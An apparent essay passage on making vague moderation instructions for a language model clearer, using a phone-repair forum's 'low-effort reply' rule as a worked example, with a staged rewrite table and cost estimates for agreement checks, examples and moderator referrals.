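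Vague wording may not help people with different views agree, although it is often defended on those grounds. In four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment on group discussion, more ambiguous statements attracted less strong agreement and won over few opponents. These findings are correlations, and a forum's rule may differ from a political proposal, but they give little reason to keep a rule vague to avoid conflict.

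The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and OpenAI defends a reading that everyone can see and dispute. Moderation requires a decision, because a post either stays up or comes down. A forum can publish the reading its model applies, let members appeal, and change the text when an appeal succeeds. In a summary, the model doesn't have to choose, so if members disagree about whether an answer was low-effort, it can report the disagreement.

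### One vague instruction, rewritten

Suppose the moderators of a phone-repair forum want a model to flag low-effort replies. The table shows how they can make the instruction clearer in stages. The second row replaces the first, and each later row adds to the ones above it.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Flag low-effort replies. |
| Name the audience | Flag replies that regular members of this phone-repair forum would call low-effort. |
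| Define the word | A reply is low-effort if it gives the person who asked nothing to try or check. Length and sources don't matter. |
| Add borderline examples | "Reseat the battery cable" is fine. "Just google it" is low-effort. "Take it to a shop" is low-effort, unless the battery is swollen. |
| Ask when unsure | If a reply could reasonably count either way, don't flag it. Send it to a moderator and state both readings. |

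Naming the audience takes a few words and needs no upkeep. It helps only if the model has already learned what such members expect, which is doubtful for a small forum. If the original instruction led the model to flag every short reply, the new one might too.

Members have to spend time agreeing on the definition. To check whether they agree, the moderators can have ten members apply it to 20 real replies and then calculate the DELTA score. With two questions per reply and ten seconds per question, this takes each member about seven minutes. A definition also creates a political problem, since members who do care about sources have now lost the argument.

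"Take it to a shop" shows why a definition isn't enough. It meets the definition because it gives the person something to do, but members of a repair forum find it useless. Yet it is the best advice available for a swollen battery, which can catch fire. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing the principles of Constitutional AI with human decisions about varied cases, because a word like "just" leaves the interpretation to the model. OpenAI's practice of using a few examples close to the boundary suits a short prompt. The best candidates are replies that divided the ten members or got different verdicts from two models. Someone has to collect and update these examples, and they make every prompt longer. The model may also learn an exception for swollen batteries and miss the general point about safety, so the moderators should test it with a question about a phone that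 has been in salt water.

A model that asks moderators when it is unsure takes up their time for as long as it is in use. If the forum gets 1,000 replies a day and the model refers 5% of them, a moderator who needs 30 seconds for each will spend 25 minutes a day. The model may also be confident when it shouldn't be. A more dependable method is to word the instruction in several ways and refer the replies on which the verdicts differ, though this takes more calls to the model. In a chat, the user has to answer the model's question before getting any help, which is worthwhile before the model deletes files but not before it chooses an adjective.

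The moderators can test each version of the instruction on the same 100 replies that members have already judged, and stop when a longer version no longer brings the model's judgments closer to the members'. A small model may reach that point early, or even get worse, if its judgments depend only on the words "low-effort" and "google".
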